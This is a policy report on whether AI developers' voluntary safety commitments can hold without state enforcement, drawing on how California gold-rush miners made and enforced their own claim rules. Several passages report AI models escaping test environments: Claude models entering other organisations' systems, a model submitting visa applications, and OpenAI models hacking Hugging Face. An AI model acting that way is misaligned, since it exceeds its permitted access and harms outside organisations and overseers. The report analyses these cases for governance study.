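# Can AI developers' voluntary safety commitments hold without state enforcement? Evidence from the gold-rush mining camps

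## What AI developers have promised, and what it means for a promise to hold

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 they have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and to let outside evaluators check their work. Some have promised to stop training or releasing a model that looks too dangerous. Most of these promises came with no penalty for breaking them.

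The newest pledges have deadlines. On 3 December 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to set internal safety standards, and to aim for a board-level review of compliance, by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown, as LaCasse points out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, and there may be none.

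People hold roughly three views of such promises. Some expect developers to keep them because developers profit from being trusted. Others expect developers to break them as soon as keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. Still others think that only a state can make developers keep them.

### The promises since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. Eight more companies joined that September. Promises about particular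 models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. A company that broke a promise risked embarrassment, but the document set no penalty.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. At a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies, including xAI and companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, agreed to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risk below the threshold. This pause commitment would cost a company more than any other commitment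 in these documents, but it too carried no penalty for breaking it.

Anthropic had published the first safety framework in September 2023, before Seoul. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published a framework, which was the part of the Seoul promise that outsiders could most easily check. Some of the eight may never have trained a model near the frontier, so the shortfall is probably less serious than it looks, but they had still promised to publish.

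Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development, though these were not all the same companies. These counts don't capture how much the wording varied. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI required safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and even during development for a model with "Critical" capability, whether or not it planned to release that model. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

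All twelve companies also planned to update their frameworks over time, which is reasonable because knowledge of the risks changes quickly. But this means a developer can avoid a threshold by rewriting it, without breaking its promise. Some developers have since weakened their pause commitments.

The September 2026 accord followed a run of disclosures about AI testing incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei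 (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Most reports at the time said Musk signed for xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) and the December reports attribute the same signature to SpaceX.

The accord has four commitments, which its text calls layers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes them at length:

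- Internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends). The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes what they turn up.
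- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. News reports describe these commitments with words like "must" and "mandates", but that wording is the reporters' own. In Mascellino's account, companies "should" establish the layers, and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirement.

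Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to TechSpot, a company can apparently pick its own evaluator and keep the findings private. Two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, played the document down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that both told reporters it was "a start". Basu also notes that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

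The original accord had no dates. Under the December 2026 schedule, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes that the schedule sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditor had reported. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding", but this seems to be a slip. The Semafor report that LaCasse relies on calls the accord "nonbinding", in the passage that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reproduces.

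The government is still involved. The White House has a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. By mid-October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported, the force was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". OpenAI also faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though the plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud statute and not on any promise. So a signatory that ignored the accord might still face consequences from Washington or a court, but it has no way of knowing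 what they would be.

The latest document is the ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles had met AI leaders in September. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026), and humans should always remain in control of it. Other principles concern the fair sharing of benefits, the environment, and caution at the frontier. The document treats this caution as common sense, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

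It is hard to establish who is bound by the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, writes of "signatories" such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only people who "contributed to the development" of the principles, among them participants from those companies and from Amazon. The foundation offers values against which people might judge their choices, and says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Because the principles set no threshold or deadline, it is difficult to say what would count as a breach, let alone what would follow from one.

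Some binding law now exists alongside the promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable models. The question of whether commitments hold without state enforcement is therefore clearest for 2023 to 2025, before most of these duties applied. For later years, it is still a fair question about conduct that the law leaves to developers. Under the California law, for example, each developer still describes its own approach to setting thresholds.

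### What "hold" means

People who disagree about voluntary commitments are often answering different questions. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model until an outside evaluator has tested whether it can help users with biological weapons.

1. The promise may stay on paper. The company publishes it, and no evaluator ever gets access to a model.
2. The company may keep it while that is cheap. The evaluator needs a week, and the product team needed the week anyway.
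3. The company may keep it when that is costly. The tests on the next model take three months, a competitor is about to release something similar, and the company waits and loses customers.
4. The promise may survive a rival's breach. The competitor had made the same promise and has dropped it. The company goes on waiting, although the public is now exposed to the competitor's untested model whatever the company does.

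From here on, a commitment "holds" only if the company keeps it when that requires a real sacrifice, or keeps it after a rival has broken the same promise. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, and it changes what counts as evidence. If all six companies hire an auditor by 31 December, they will have acted on the accord, but that will be little evidence of whether any of them would delay a valuable model because the auditor was unhappy with it. A long record of compliance in easy conditions is weak evidence too, because a company that would keep its promise whatever the sacrifice behaves the same as one that would drop it at the first opportunity until keeping it becomes difficult.

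Some developers include a competitor clause in their commitments, which lets them relax a safeguard if rivals do not keep a comparable one. A developer that uses the clause has not broken its promise, because it never promised to keep the safeguard regardless of what rivals did, but its restraint still did not survive a rival's breach.

A promise also has to be specific enough to break. A company could keep a promise of "prudence at the frontier" without changing any of its decisions, so keeping it would not be evidence of restraint.

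### Rent, open access, self-enforcing rules and outsiders

The later arguments use a few ideas from economics, which a blackberry patch can illustrate. Suppose the patch lies on common land beside a village and bears £100 worth of fruit a year, however many people pick it. A picker gives up £20 of wages to spend the day there, so one person picking alone gains £80. That £80 is the rent, which is what a resource yields beyond the cost of the labour and capital used on it.

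Now suppose nobody can keep anyone else away, which economists call open access. A second picker comes, since half the fruit is worth £50 and a day's wages are only £20. Together the two clear £60. More people come as long as a share is worth more than a day's wages, and with *n* pickers the total rent is 100 − 20*n* pounds, which reaches zero at five pickers. The village still eats the blackberries, but nobody is better off than if they had gone to work, a loss known as rent dissipation. Haste can also cause it, because anyone who expects the patch to be bare by September will pick in August, when the fruit is sour. Similarly, the worry about AI developers is that a company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut its testing short.

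The villagers might agree that nobody picks before September, but whether the agreement lasts depends on what a cheat stands to lose. A rule is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, even with no outside enforcer. Drivers in France keep to the right, for example, because driving on the left would put them in the path of oncoming traffic. The September rule doesn't seem self-enforcing, since a villager who picks in August gets the whole crop. It could become self-enforcing if the neighbours found out and stopped lending the cheat their tools, and if the tools were worth more than the fruit. Much of the argument about AI commitments is over whether developers have something similarly valuable to withhold from a developer that breaks its commitments.

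Then a family from the next town stops at the patch in August. They never agreed to the rule, and every villager who has waited has left more fruit for them. They are outsiders, meaning people who compete for the same gain without having accepted the rule. The September 2026 accord has outsiders too. Its six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both publish safety frameworks, or any Chinese developer.

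The mining camps of the California gold rush are a useful comparison because miners faced all of these problems at once, with real money at stake and no government able to help. When the rush began in 1848, the United States was only just taking California over from Mexico, and Congress had passed no law on who could mine the gold there. Strangers racing each other for the same ground held meetings, wrote rules for the surrounding area, and allowed each miner a limited claim. Many of those rules lasted. Economists and legal historians have argued for fifty years about why, and about how secure a miner's claim really was, and their work provides a record of rules, breaches and newcomers to draw on. They do not write about AI, and the inferences from miners to AI developers are this report's own. One clear weakness of the comparison is that a miner who accepted the rules got a piece of ground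 and could start digging the same day, whereas a developer that keeps a pause commitment has to hold off on work it could profit from.

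## How California gold miners wrote and enforced their own rules

### No mining law and few soldiers

On 24 January 1848 a carpenter named James Marshall found gold at a sawmill he was building on the American River in California. Nine days later Mexico signed a treaty giving California to the United States, although the news took months to arrive. On 12 February the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring a mine and put nothing in their place. According to the economists Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), Mason wanted to protect landowners from prospectors who might use Mexican law to claim the minerals under their land. The order also meant that nobody could get legal title to a mine.

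California still had other laws, because Mexican law generally stayed in force under military rule (Goode and Caragozian, 2023, *California Without Law*). Local officials called alcaldes applied it, acting as judge, lawmaker and executive. Walter Colton, the alcalde of Monterey, was responsible for every crime, debt and disputed land title within three hundred miles. Murder and theft were therefore illegal in the goldfields, but hardly anyone was there to arrest a murderer. A miner who dug right beside another miner had stolen nothing, because neither owned the ground and both were technically trespassing on federal land.

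The army could not evict the miners because its soldiers were leaving to dig for gold. A soldier earned $7 a month, while a miner in the autumn of 1848 averaged about $20 a day, according to the economist John Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*. The number of soldiers in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, though Mason had discharged some of them when the war ended. In October 1848, five warships at Monterey could not land a man because sailors deserted as soon as they got ashore. The authorities offered up to $500 for capturing a deserter, and Mason threatened to arrest miners for trespassing unless they helped, but neither worked. The army had recovered to more than 800 men by 1852. Even so, Umbeck found no evidence that federal troops interfered with the miners before 1866, when Congress passed its first law on the subject.

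### Digging without claims in 1848

By the end of 1848 between 5,000 and 10,000 people were mining, and none had an agreed right to a particular piece of ground. That October, Colton saw a man strike gold while digging a hole for a tent pole. About forty people were soon digging around the hole with picks, and the finder had no better right to the gold than anyone else. The legal historian Andrea McDowell retells the story in another chapter of *Property in Land and Other Resources*. In other rich spots, four or five men dug inside a circle six feet across.

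Some miners had arrived in companies with written rules. Members of one company agreed to share the cost of oxen and food, not to abandon the sick, and to let each man keep whatever gold he dug. The last rule gave a man who found a rich spot reason to hide it and dig fast, and gave his companions reason to spy on him and rush in beside him. This was rent dissipation, as on the blackberry patch. Umbeck reports that miners gave up the arrangement early in the rush, as newcomers filled the best ground.

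Sharing by the cradle was more successful. A cradle was a wooden box on rockers, in which water washed dirt over a row of cleats that trapped the gold. Two men with a cradle could wash about 300 pans of dirt a day, roughly three times as many as with pans alone. Partners, usually two to four of them, took turns digging, carrying, pouring and rocking, and divided the gold equally, except that a man could keep any nugget of more than half an ounce that he found before it went into the cradle. Such a nugget was worth at least $8 and was easy to pocket, and Umbeck thinks the partners made the exception so they wouldn't have to watch each other. The finer gold collected in the cradle, and the partners cleaned it out together. By early 1849 this was the most common arrangement in the mines.

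Mason toured the goldfields in July 1848 and was surprised at how peaceful they were. A miner who found a spot too crowded could usually move upstream, since the known goldfields grew to more than 10,000 square miles within six months of the discovery. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, a study of early water law, however, describes bloodshed as fairly regular before the miners organised. The two accounts may differ partly because they describe different years, since reports of crime rose sharply after 1849.

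### From a tool in a hole to a miners' meeting

The first claims were the holes miners dug. If a miner went to buy flour and left a pick or shovel in the hole, others assumed the miner would return and left the hole alone. McDowell compares this to leaving a coat on an armchair in a busy café, which keeps the seat for a few minutes but not for the afternoon. At Foster's Bar in November 1848, miners respected a claim once its holder had cleared away the topsoil. Nobody recorded how the custom began. McDowell suggests that as miners dug deeper and stayed in one place for days, others came to recognise the work they had put in. In September 1849 the miner Felix Wierzbicki, whom Clay and Wright quote, described the rule about tools as "adopted by silent consent of all".

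The miners' meetings therefore had a custom to build on. The earliest written rules allowed claims of between 10 by 10 feet and 15 by 15 feet, about the size of the hole a miner would have dug anyway. Umbeck says claims began with the meetings of 1849, but he was looking for explicit agreements and found none from 1848 that gave a miner a piece of ground. He and McDowell disagree more about what counts as a rule than about what happened.

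Ground became scarce in 1849. Nearly 40,000 people landed at San Francisco that year, others came overland, and by December California had about 107,000 inhabitants. The custom about tools protected a miner's hole, but it didn't settle how far he could extend it toward his neighbour's.

Charles Shinn's *Mining-Camps* (1885) includes an account by an old miner named Morey of the camp at Gold Hill, in Nevada County, in 1850. A few prospectors had found gold in a creek bed, and within a week fifteen or twenty men were digging there, each wherever he liked. Then two of the workings came close together, and one of the miners complained. His friends went round the camp, which by now held at least fifty people, asking everyone to meet that evening. At the meeting, the miners elected a chairman, set the boundaries of the camp at about three miles by two, made a few rules on the size of claims, and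 discussed thieves. Later meetings settled disputes over claims by vote. The whole meeting acted as the jury, and the chairman picked men to carry out its sentences.

A mining district was an area whose miners had adopted common rules in this way. Most miners' meetings decided by majority, and the majority could be hard to resist. On the Yuba River, six or eight miners from a nearby camp visited two men who had found gold in a canyon and proposed to organise a new camp and share the find. One of the two discoverers told Shinn that they could not have objected even if they had wanted to. Each miner got a strip ten feet wide along the river, and the discoverers had first choice. But meetings could also fail to settle anything important, as one near Illinois Town did because those present had so many clashing interests.

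Clay and Wright object to Umbeck calling these rules contracts. A contract binds the people who sign it, but a district's rules bound everyone who mined there, including those who arrived after the meeting. Miners without claims could usually attend and vote. The September 2026 accord is closer to a contract in this respect, because only six companies made promises in it.

### What a district code contained

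A mining district's written rules are known as a district code. One of the most quoted codes comes from Jackass Gulch, a very rich ravine near Sonora. According to Shinn, its miners first organised in 1848, with unwritten rules and claims ten feet square. The surviving code dates from a meeting on 16 October 1852, although Umbeck quotes it in his account of late 1849. The longer code of Kelsey, another mining town, dates from 1856. Clay and Wright examined 52 codes from 1850 to 1852, and the last column of the table shows how many of them contain each provision.

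| Provision | Jackass Gulch, 1852 | Kelsey, 1856 | Codes with it, of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of the district | Jackass and Soldier Gulches and their tributaries | One mile from the town | 9 |
| Largest claim | 100 by 100 feet | 150 by 60 feet on worked ground; 100 by 50 in new ravines; 100 by 100 on hills | 52 |
| Number of claims | One by occupation; more by purchase, with a witnessed bill of sale | One by occupation and one by purchase; an extra one for a discoverer | 47 |
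| Notice | Posted on the claim, renewed every ten days until there is water | Entered in the recorder's book within five days | 30 (marking), 33 (recording) |
| Work | Claim lost after five days without work, once there is water | The same, and work must start within ten days of the water's arrival | 42 |
| Disputes | Jury of five | Only miners may be jurors or arbitrators | 24 |

The rules a miner had to follow depended on the boundaries of the mining district. The next gulch might have different rules, because a claim that would support a miner on a rich river bar could be worthless at the same size on a dry hillside. Umbeck lists boundaries among the provisions found in almost every code he collected, but only nine of Clay and Wright's 52 early codes have them. This is probably partly because later codes defined boundaries more often, and Umbeck's collection runs well past the rush.

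Limits on the size and number of claims stopped the first arrivals from taking everything. According to *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866*, early prospectors had tried to hold enormous tracts and rent them out to others. McDowell thinks one claim per miner was probably the rule even where nobody had written it down. A popular comic piece of 1853, *The Miner's Ten Commandments*, begins "Thou shalt have no other claim than one".

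Miners gave notice of a claim so that a stranger could see whether the ground was free. In some districts a signed paper on a stake was enough. In others miners had to dig a ditch around the claim or have it entered in a book, and at Kelsey the recorder charged a dollar for each entry. McDowell says that miners seem to have largely ignored the duty to register, so the rules on registration are weak evidence that anyone kept careful records.

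Miners had to work their claims to keep them. At Jackass Gulch, a miner lost a claim after five days without work, unless he was ill or had another good reason. Five days gave him time to fetch supplies or look at another gulch, but not to hold ground idle in the hope of selling it when prices rose. Elsewhere, the Springfield district required one day's work in every three, and Gold Spring one in every seven. The work requirement applied only when there was water, because miners needed water to separate gold from dirt and many gulches were dry for months. At Kelsey, miners could leave their claims unworked from July to the beginning of November.

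The work requirement is nearly the opposite of a pause commitment, because a miner who stopped digging lost the claim. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the September 2026 accord reserves anything for a developer while it pauses.

More than half of the early codes include no means of settling disputes, and the rest provide only limited ones. In the version of the Jackass Gulch code that Shinn prints, for example, the jury of five decides only disputes about purchased claims. Clay and Wright think miners wrote their codes to add to customs that everyone in the diggings already knew. If they are right, a district may have had rules that its code doesn't mention.

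### Neighbours and claim jumpers

No district had a police force, so miners relied on each other to protect their claims. If a miner kept the rules, the others nearby would help drive off anyone who tried to take his ground. If he broke them, they treated his claim as open to anyone and stood aside. Umbeck takes this from an account of one set of diggings in 1849, so it may not fit every camp, but the notices that miners posted suggest the same mixture of law and force. One declared a claim valid "cordin to Clear Creek District Law, backed up by shotgun amendments". At La Grange, in Stanislaus County, if a miner refused to accept the arbitrators' decision, the others were to assemble and compel him to.

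A miner who broke the work rule might never face a trial or a fine. Instead, his neighbours would do nothing when a stranger tried to take over his claim. This took no effort and spared them the time and possible danger of helping him.

In the goldfields, claim jumping meant taking over another miner's claim, and it was often lawful. Suppose a miner at Kelsey starts work when the rains return in November, then leaves for a week to look at a strike two valleys away. Because he is not ill, he loses his claim under the code. A newcomer finds the hole idle, pays the recorder a dollar and begins to dig. The newcomer is a claim jumper, but the neighbours ought to protect him when the first miner comes back.

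Clay and Wright call jumping the most common method of acquiring a claim. To get a claim back, a miner had to show that he had been there first and that he had kept the work rules. Most miners were searching for one of a few very rich deposits and quickly left disappointing claims, so a district needed rules for passing claims on to other miners as much as rules for protecting them. Seven of the nine articles in a September 1851 code covering three camps in Tuolumne County restrict what a claim holder may do.

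Umbeck argues from miners' behavior that their claims were secure. They spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might earn nothing for months, and by 1850 most districts let miners buy and sell claims, some of which went for thousands of dollars. Nobody would pay that much for ground that a stranger could lawfully take the next morning. Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law*, reply that the codes gave equal attention to claim jumpers and claim holders, which resulted in "chronic insecurity and litigation".

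These positions are closer than they seem. A miner who worked a claim every day had little to fear from a lawful jumper, but being away was risky, and the codes were vague about absence. Of the 52 early codes, only four defined abandonment and only eight listed excuses for not working. A miner who had spent six days in bed with a fever could easily return to find somebody else working the claim and have to argue for the right to it.

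### The end of the rush and the surviving record

The rush lasted about four years. California's gold production and its number of miners both peaked in 1852, and *Mining Camp Democracy* (Limbaugh, 2022) dates the end of the rush to the same year. Afterwards, corporations bought up the best ground, and many of the people who mined it worked for wages. Plenty of gold remained, but much of it lay in deep gravel or inside quartz rock, where a pan and a shovel were not much use. Miners dug long tunnels, crushed rock by machine and, from the late 1850s, washed hillsides away with jets of water. One company started with a hundred members and spent $125,000 tunnelling into Cement Hill, in El Dorado County.

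Claims grew as the easy gold ran out. The limit at Jackass Gulch rose from ten feet square in the early days to a hundred feet square by 1852, so a miner could hold a hundred times as much ground. The camp declined anyway, and in 1856 it had 22 voters.

Most of the written evidence comes from the end of this period. Many of the rules of 1849 were never written down, and fire destroyed most of those that were. According to Umbeck, Dutch Flat was the only mining town that did not burn down at least once. He collected nearly 200 codes, equal to about 40 per cent of the number of districts he estimated. He believed that the codes' format had changed little since 1849, but he had very few originals from that year to check against.

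Most of the codes in Umbeck's collection were probably written after the rush. Clay and Wright assembled 147 codes from between 1849 and 1880, all but ten of which are also in Umbeck's collection. Only the 52 in the table were written from 1850 to 1852, so almost all of the other 95, close to two-thirds of the total, date from after the rush. These later codes are good evidence of what miners in settled districts wanted, but much weaker evidence of how strangers first reached agreement in a crowded ravine. Historians depend on diaries, letters and the memories of old men for that. The pioneers who wrote to Shinn in the 1880s all remembered good order, but he admits that they were often hazy about details.

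A surviving code also doesn't prove that anyone obeyed it. Limbaugh compared codes with thousands of claim records from Montana and Idaho and concluded that codes are unreliable guides to what miners did. He cites a study by Karen Clay, which found that California codes had little effect or fell out of use if they did not provide for miners to enforce them on each other. He also cites James Stewart, who studied twenty-five camps in California, Colorado and Montana and found that miners were more likely to follow their codes in small camps whose people shared a culture.

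## The view that commitments can hold because developers gain from them

Miners had no police, but many kept their districts' rules, and the simplest explanation is that they benefited from doing so. Some people expect AI developers to keep their voluntary commitments for the same reason. A company that tests its models carefully, or stops training a dangerous one, loses time. It may still gain more than it loses if customers, employees and governments notice its caution.

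### When a rule is worth making

To explain why people make rules about property, Umbeck argued that they agree on a rule and enforce it when the gain outweighs the effort of negotiating and policing it. The economist Harold Demsetz had argued that hunters in Labrador divided up their hunting grounds once the European fur trade made furs more valuable. Umbeck objected that Demsetz had left out the work of making and enforcing rules. Miners had to meet and argue over who got which ground, and afterwards somebody had to catch trespassers and drive them off.

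Richer ground doesn't automatically meet this condition, because the costs rise too. Umbeck treats every miner as a potential thief who will steal whenever he gains from it, so valuable ground needs more guarding, and each miner will also argue harder for a bigger share. To predict that rules appear as ground becomes more valuable, Umbeck has to assume that the costs rise more slowly than the value.

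Umbeck's diagram plots the gain and cost of making a rule against the value of the ground. The gain equals the ground's full value, because without a rule the miners would compete all of it away, so the gain line rises from zero at 45 degrees. The cost line is flatter, and it starts above zero because getting people to a meeting takes time even if the ground turns out to be worthless. Miners make a rule only when the ground is valuable enough for the gain to exceed the cost, which is to the right of where the lines cross.

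Suppose a meeting to agree on a rule costs a group of miners $30 in lost digging, and each dollar the ground is worth adds 40 cents of arguing and guarding. On ground worth $20, a rule would cost $38, so the miners wouldn't make one. On ground worth $50, the cost would equal the gain. On ground worth $200, the rule would cost $110 and leave the miners $90 better off. But if each dollar of value added $1.10 of arguing and guarding, no ground would be rich enough to justify a rule.

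The history broadly fits Umbeck's account, since miners mostly did without agreed claims in 1848, when good ground was plentiful, and held meetings in 1849, when it was scarce. But Umbeck assumes the slope of the cost line without measuring it. *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, by the economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill in Mises Daily, makes a similar argument about the American West as a whole. Private groups there turned to arbitration because they found it cheaper than fighting. Anderson and Hill concede that government was "always lurking in the background".

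Umbeck was writing about gold, but his condition also supports the best argument for optimism about AI commitments. As models become more capable, accidents do more harm, so a shared rule against careless training or release is worth more to everyone who might suffer from one. The reward for secretly breaking the rule also grows. The optimistic argument therefore requires that the resources needed to police the rule grow more slowly than the stakes.

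OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If that share stays the same as the activity grows, the cost line rises gently, as Umbeck assumed. However, the estimate is for a company monitoring its own models. Monitoring a rival is probably harder, because the rival controls access to its computers and records.

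### What a developer might gain

A developer that keeps its safety promises might gain in four ways:

- Customers and investors trust it.
- Researchers who would otherwise leave stay.
- It has fewer of the accidents that discredit the whole industry.
- Governments feel less pressure to pass harsher laws.

The evidence that customers reward caution is weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, evidently thinks reassurance matters, since he told CNBC in September 2026 that the company had to make "very confident safety cases" so that people would not have "a bunch of anxiety" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But customers didn't leave OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September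 they were using its new model, Astra, so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Perhaps they trusted the safeguards OpenAI had added, but they may simply have wanted the best model.

Selling shares to the public could either strengthen or weaken developers' reasons to keep their safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Buyers of those shares have good reason to worry about a model that breaks into other companies' systems, but they also have reason to worry about a company that releases its models late.

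The evidence about staff is better. Axios lists four people who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work in August. Freedman is an outsider, and Axios doesn't say why the four left. Still, researchers are hard to replace and can join a rival, so they are better placed than most customers to penalize a developer that breaks a promise.

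Accidents clearly affect the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* links the White House meeting of 29 September to the Hugging Face hack. If that is right, an accident at one company helped bring executives from six companies to Washington. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the hacking incidents were a reason not to put so much faith in self-policing by any of the leading developers. Every developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because a company that skips a safeguard keeps all the savings and bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

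The timing of the September 2026 accord makes it look like a bargain to avoid new laws. The companies signed as calls for tighter controls were growing, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, and Duball reported the next day that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The companies already had little to fear from the White House, because Trump had promised earlier on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development, but they may have been thinking of Congress or the states. However, the promises of 2023 and 2024 did not stop California from passing Senate Bill 53.

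### The supporters' case for the accord

Supporters of voluntary commitments also argue that companies and officials can write and refine them much faster than laws, as the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with private sector commitments* (2023) did in response to the first White House pledges. Six companies signed the accord about two months after the Hugging Face hack and agreed on deadlines about two months after that. A legislature probably would not have moved as fast, but quick agreement is not evidence that the companies will comply.

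Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Narayanan pointed out that innovation includes making models safer as well as more capable. A rigid law might keep developers using a safeguard that they would otherwise soon have improved.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published qualified support. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato's writers don't welcome every kind of new oversight. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, argued shortly before the accord that new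 governance should be limited to two situations. One is a clear market failure that holds back the use of AI or research on it, and the other is legal uncertainty that prevents important development. (FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.)

Some of the signatories have reservations too. Amodei told reporters at the White House that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support" and accepted slowing the development of more capable models if necessary.

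Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised them before. What developers gave up earlier in 2026 is a better test of whether they will accept a real loss to protect their reputations.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored these uses one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Work on customer products and some other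 research continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini cites outside estimates that investigating the hack used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. That is tiny for an industry whose leading firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and it covers the accident but not the pause. Delaying the largest run probably cost more.

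In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had already promised to "halt further development" if a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, until the company had specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for such a model. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had.

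The hack explains the start of OpenAI's two-week pause better than the company's commitment to pause does, although this looks like a kept commitment and Forlini reports it as one. OpenAI wrote of the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it began by 4 August, at least three days before the company reached its preliminary judgment about Astra. The commitment may explain why OpenAI went on holding back so much of its work on Astra, though some training and testing of the model continued under the strictest security. The framework arguably allowed that work, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the standards.

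Self-interest would explain much of the August pause as well. Regardless of its promises, OpenAI had to close the gaps its models had escaped through or risk another attack on somebody else's systems. It was also losing safety staff. Government pressure is harder to judge. An executive order in June had created a voluntary federal review of frontier models (Liu, 2026), but the government had not published the details by August.

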